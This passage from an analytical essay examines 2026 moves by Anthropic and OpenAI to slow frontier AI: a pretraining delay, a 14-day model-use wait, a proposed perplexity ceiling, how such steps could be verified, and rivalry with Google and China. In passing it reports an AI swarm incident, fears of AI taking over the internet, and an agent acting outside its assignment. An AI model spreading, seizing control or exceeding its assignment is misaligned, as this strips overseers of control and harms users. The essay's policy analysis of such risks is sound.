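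OpenAI says the September pause came at a "real competitive cost" (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026), but has not said how large it was. By 22 November OpenAI was publishing measurements for GPT-6.2 and a newer internal model, so either training had resumed within weeks or the company had done that work before the pause.

### Amodei's plan in September

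The accident at Hugging Face worried OpenAI's competitor as well. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar motives could take over the whole internet by infecting computers and keeping control of them. On 12 September he proposed three steps, which he said companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, as banks sometimes do with government supervisors.
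- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

He made clear that pacing did not mean halting training. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Neither company committed to the second, and there is a legal reason for caution. American competition law forbids rivals to agree to limit output, because cartels raise prices that way, and two laboratories that agreed to delay their next models might have trouble convincing a court that their agreement was different. Amodei acknowledges that some useful kinds of coordination would need government support.

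### Six weeks and fourteen days

Anthropic then moved pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them has the model. Alignment means getting a model to behave as its developers intend. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if the work isn't good enough by January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces a passage in which he describes six weeks as "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

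Anthropic also moved several dozen technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that handle reinforcement learning, pretraining and running models, and more than 100 others are following, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The most sensitive models must now run on a separate cluster of computers that few people can use. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* adds that staff found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in the company's internal systems. The number of problems suggests how weak the defences had been while Anthropic was building models it considered dangerous.

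Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, staff may use the model for safety and security work but not for research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require all frontier companies to wait 60 to 90 days, and to let a qualified agency extend the wait. He compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

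The effect of waiting to use a new model depends on how much it speeds up research. Suppose the next generation would take 120 days to develop with the old model. If the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast and researchers use it immediately, the work takes 80 days. If they wait 14 days, they do 14 days of the work with the old model, and the remaining 106 days' worth takes about 71 days with the new one, for a total of about 85 days.

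| New model speeds research up by | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 80 days | 85 days | 100 days | 110 days |
| 3 times | 40 days | 49 days | 80 days | 100 days |
| 10 times | 12 days | 25 days | 66 days | 93 days |

With a modest speedup, Anthropic's rule delays the company by a few days, while the longer legal wait would slow a company noticeably. The legal wait would matter most if AI became a much better researcher, because each generation of models would take at least as long as the wait. It would also give people two or three months to study each model before it helped build another.

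The rule limits how often generations can follow one another, but not how much each can improve on the last. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025), a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes AI agents that make a year's progress in training methods every week. A two-week wait would delay the start of such progress but would not slow it afterwards.

Amodei's last principle, meant to cover this, would let the authorities block training or deployment of models that pass certain ability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He prefers this to a cap on compute, and would have a qualified body, such as the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, set the thresholds. He suggests no values for them, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* points out.

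### OpenAI's proposed ceiling

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that laboratories compare models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text it has not seen. The logarithm of perplexity is the loss that the scaling laws describe. Pachocki published OpenAI's scores, although they show competitors where the company stands. The table's middle column converts each score into the typical probability the model gives to the correct next token, assuming natural logarithms.

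| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What OpenAI says appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Over 45% | Transformative ability in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% | Not reached; OpenAI expects something but does not know what |

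The scores and descriptions come from The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki wants laboratories to agree not to exceed a set score until people can monitor AI behaviour much better, for instance with a successor to the programs that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. He expects current methods of checking alignment to get worse, and thinks AI research could produce an "avalanche" of pretraining advances as early as 2027.

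Eight days later, Altman and Greg Brockman made this part of a wider argument in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, which could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. They argued that people might lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it were too far beyond their understanding. OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up that control. The proposal doesn't specify a numerical limit, a date or who would enforce it.

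A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, noted that much recent progress came from using compute more efficiently, which a perplexity score captures and a compute limit misses. But perplexity covers only pretraining. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while reinforcement learning and longer reasoning made the models far more capable. If the laboratories had agreed in 2023 on a limit just below GPT-4's score, it would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

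Comparing companies is also hard. OpenAI tests its models on its own unpublished code, and each company divides text into tokens differently. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that no figures from other laboratories are available. An evaluator could avoid some of these problems by scoring every company's model on the same new text, per character. A harder problem is that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score. A limit at 0.70 would be a guess about a danger no one can describe, though it would at least be in place before the danger appeared.

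### How could anyone check?

Outsiders can do little to confirm Anthropic's delay. The October share-sale filing makes it likely that the company moved something, but Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside the company will see when pretraining starts. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, the delay would resemble OpenAI's accidental compliance in 2023. Another commenter replies that moving so many researchers is expensive, and a third expects that someone inside would expose a fake delay.

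Embedded evaluators could settle the question if Anthropic let them see the original schedule and confirm the new one publicly. Amodei says the company has begun working with such evaluators. The arrangement has limits, because when METR studied the speed of Anthropic's research, the company removed much of the most informative evidence before publication.

A law or treaty would need checks that don't depend on the cooperation of AI companies. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed that AI chips occasionally save a copy of the weights they are working on, so that inspectors could compare a sample with a company's account of its training. If a secret run uses 10% of a company's chips, inspectors who check 50 chips at random will find at least one chip from the run 99.5% of the time, but if it uses 1%, they will miss it more often than not. Inspectors would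 also need to know where the chips are.

The 14-day rule is harder to check than a training run. Records can show who used the new model, but somebody has to judge what the work was for. A researcher who asks a model to find out why training keeps failing may be doing safety work, capability work or both. Anthropic makes that judgment itself, and Tech Trenches found no mention in the essay of anyone logging that use or checking the 14 days. Amodei argues for a law because he thinks nobody should rely on technology companies' self-regulation as a complete solution.

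### Who gains from going slower?

Some critics think the delay suits the companies. Anthropic is already short of computing for its customers and can serve them with chips that aren't pretraining a new model, so a two-month delay might even have raised its revenue. Nobody outside the company knows how it used the chips during the delay. If the whole industry slowed, every laboratory could also spend less on its next model without falling behind. This doesn't make the proposals insincere, because an agreement that saved the companies money would also give safety research more time.

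Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. That added roughly $260 billion to the company's value, judging by the price and valuation at its listing. But index funds had to buy the shares that day because a major index was adding them. The essay also mentioned that Anthropic was replacing outside software with programs it wrote using Claude, which sent Salesforce, Adobe and Workday shares down. It is therefore hard to say how much of the rise was a response to the delay.

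Companies also kept releasing products. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before it listed. It has since paused general release of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better. *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report, says both companies have told the public that they intend to moderate the pace but not stop.

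Google has not announced a comparable delay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. The piece is opinionated and the weakest source here, but it gives specific dates. It also quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick as saying in September that the company saw "early signs" of recursive self-improvement. Customers can switch to Gemini, so Google can win sales each month that Anthropic holds back a model.

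The same piece reports an objection from Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up. He says Amodei spends pages on controlling AI and none on controlling the officials who could switch it off, and that rules for the frontier would protect companies with many lawyers. Amodei would exempt smaller companies, but a start-up trying to reach the frontier would bear the full cost of the rules once it got there. In private, Anthropic asked for milder rules. Tech Trenches describes a 37-page draft bill, leaked in October, under which only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and only if there was an immediate danger of losses above $1 billion or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, whereas Amodei now wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed.

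### Is it far too little?

Other critics think the measures are much too weak. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei about state laws and liability, but says even the best practice Anthropic hopes others will copy is "woefully inadequate". He argues that by racing to the front to set an example, the company makes others race too, and that it could set much the same example from second place. A coalition organised by the non-profit Center for AI Safety has declared that Anthropic is not a safe laboratory. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thanked OpenAI for publishing its perplexity scores and said it had shared more than Anthropic had.

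A commenter on StanislavKrym's post defends Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic gets to superintelligence quickly and 60% if a less careful company does. Stopping and letting the others go ahead would then lower the chance from 80% to 60%. Now suppose that a delay would raise the chance to 85% if Anthropic still got there first, but would add a one in five risk that a rival overtakes it. The overall chance would be 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 60%, or 80%, the same as without the delay. The delay would be worthwhile if the risk were smaller.

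The 60% figure is the weak part of the calculation, because companies tend to think they are the careful ones, as OpenAI's founders did when they compared themselves with DeepMind. If every laboratory believes its rivals' odds are 60%, they will all hurry, including the careless ones. The calculation also assumes the competition is fixed, but a law could change it for everyone.

### Washington and Beijing

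Such a law would need government support. The Trump administration called its 2025 plan for AI *Winning the Race*, and in September 2026 the president said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". That month he signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies on internal controls and outside auditors. The White House also agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The politics may change in January, when Democrats take control of Congress. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had compared political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's slow-speaking tree.

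The administration doesn't always act as though it were in a race. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25% of the proceeds. These chips were far better than those Nvidia could previously sell to China. A government mainly afraid of Chinese AI would be unlikely to allow this. Amodei instead wants tighter controls on chips and on Chinese companies' remote use of foreign data centres.

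The usual objection to an American slowdown is that China would catch up. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. If Chinese laboratories did not slow down, a six-week delay would use up an eighth to a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead.

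Chinese laboratories would probably lose some speed if American ones slowed down, because part of their speed comes from following. A follower knows which methods work, can read what the leader publishes, and can train on a stronger model's answers, which researchers call distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic wants stricter rules against China, so it has an interest in making this accusation. But Liang Wenfeng, who founded the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, told an interviewer in 2024 that the real gap between the two countries was one of originality versus imitation, and that China could not always follow.

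To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose American models gain 12 points a year on some scale of ability. Chinese laboratories would gain 6 on their own, and copying adds one more point a year for every point they are behind. The gap settles at 6 points, or six months of American progress, because both sides then gain 12 a year. If the Americans slowed to 9 points a year, the gap would shrink gradually to 3 points, or four months. It would close only if they slowed to 6, the speed the Chinese could manage alone. The effect of an American slowdown therefore depends on that speed, which nobody outside the Chinese laboratories knows and which changes as they train more researchers and get more chips.

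The lead would end much faster if a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the best American model, because years of spending would then give little advantage. Anthropic used its six-week delay partly to protect its weights, so the delay may have preserved more of the lead than it lost.

### The record and the six accounts

The rivalry account predicts that a leader slows down when it has a verifiable agreement or when its rival falls behind. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had an agreement. The commenter who defended Anthropic suspects that Chinese laboratories had begun to fall behind because American companies had made distillation harder, so the companies were less worried about them. If he is right, the account fits fairly well. It explains less well why the two companies waited while Google, a strong rival, kept releasing models. Rivalry seems to have limited how long the companies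 would wait but not prevented them from waiting.

The delays fit the economic account because they cost the companies little. Anthropic went on selling its existing models, its shares rose, and spending did not fall. OpenAI gave up more by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, but an agent that acts outside its assignment could lose a company customers and get it sued. Governments kept supporting an industry they expected to bring growth.

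The order of events does not fit the momentum account well. On that account, ordinary pressure should work best early, before companies have invested heavily in data centres. Yet no laboratory agreed to pause in 2023, when the industry was small by present standards, and two of the leaders postponed work in 2026, when investment was many times larger. Hughes allowed for exceptions through catastrophe and conversion, and the attack on Hugging Face followed by Amodei's change of mind looks like a mild version of both. But the companies resumed or promised to resume within weeks, which is consistent with momentum.

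Curiosity had little to do with the delays, since nobody ran out of money, although Anthropic continued its small-scale research during the postponement. The view that the wish to extend human powers drives AI development gets some support from OpenAI's Altman, who would let the limit on AI rise as people's own abilities grow. OpenAI's actions support it less, since nothing the company paused was a tool for extending people's abilities rather than replacing people.

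In 2026 the companies slowed because some of their own predictions about AI seemed to be coming true. The belief account had instead predicted that work would decline when such predictions failed. People who thought AI was an ordinary product would not propose a ceiling on superintelligence, so the companies' main argument for restraint came from the same belief that led people to build them.

January will be a better test of the companies' motives than their own documents, because Anthropic has said it will wait longer if its safeguards are not ready. If it waits several months longer while Google keeps releasing models and shareholders complain, profit and rivalry will not easily explain the delay.
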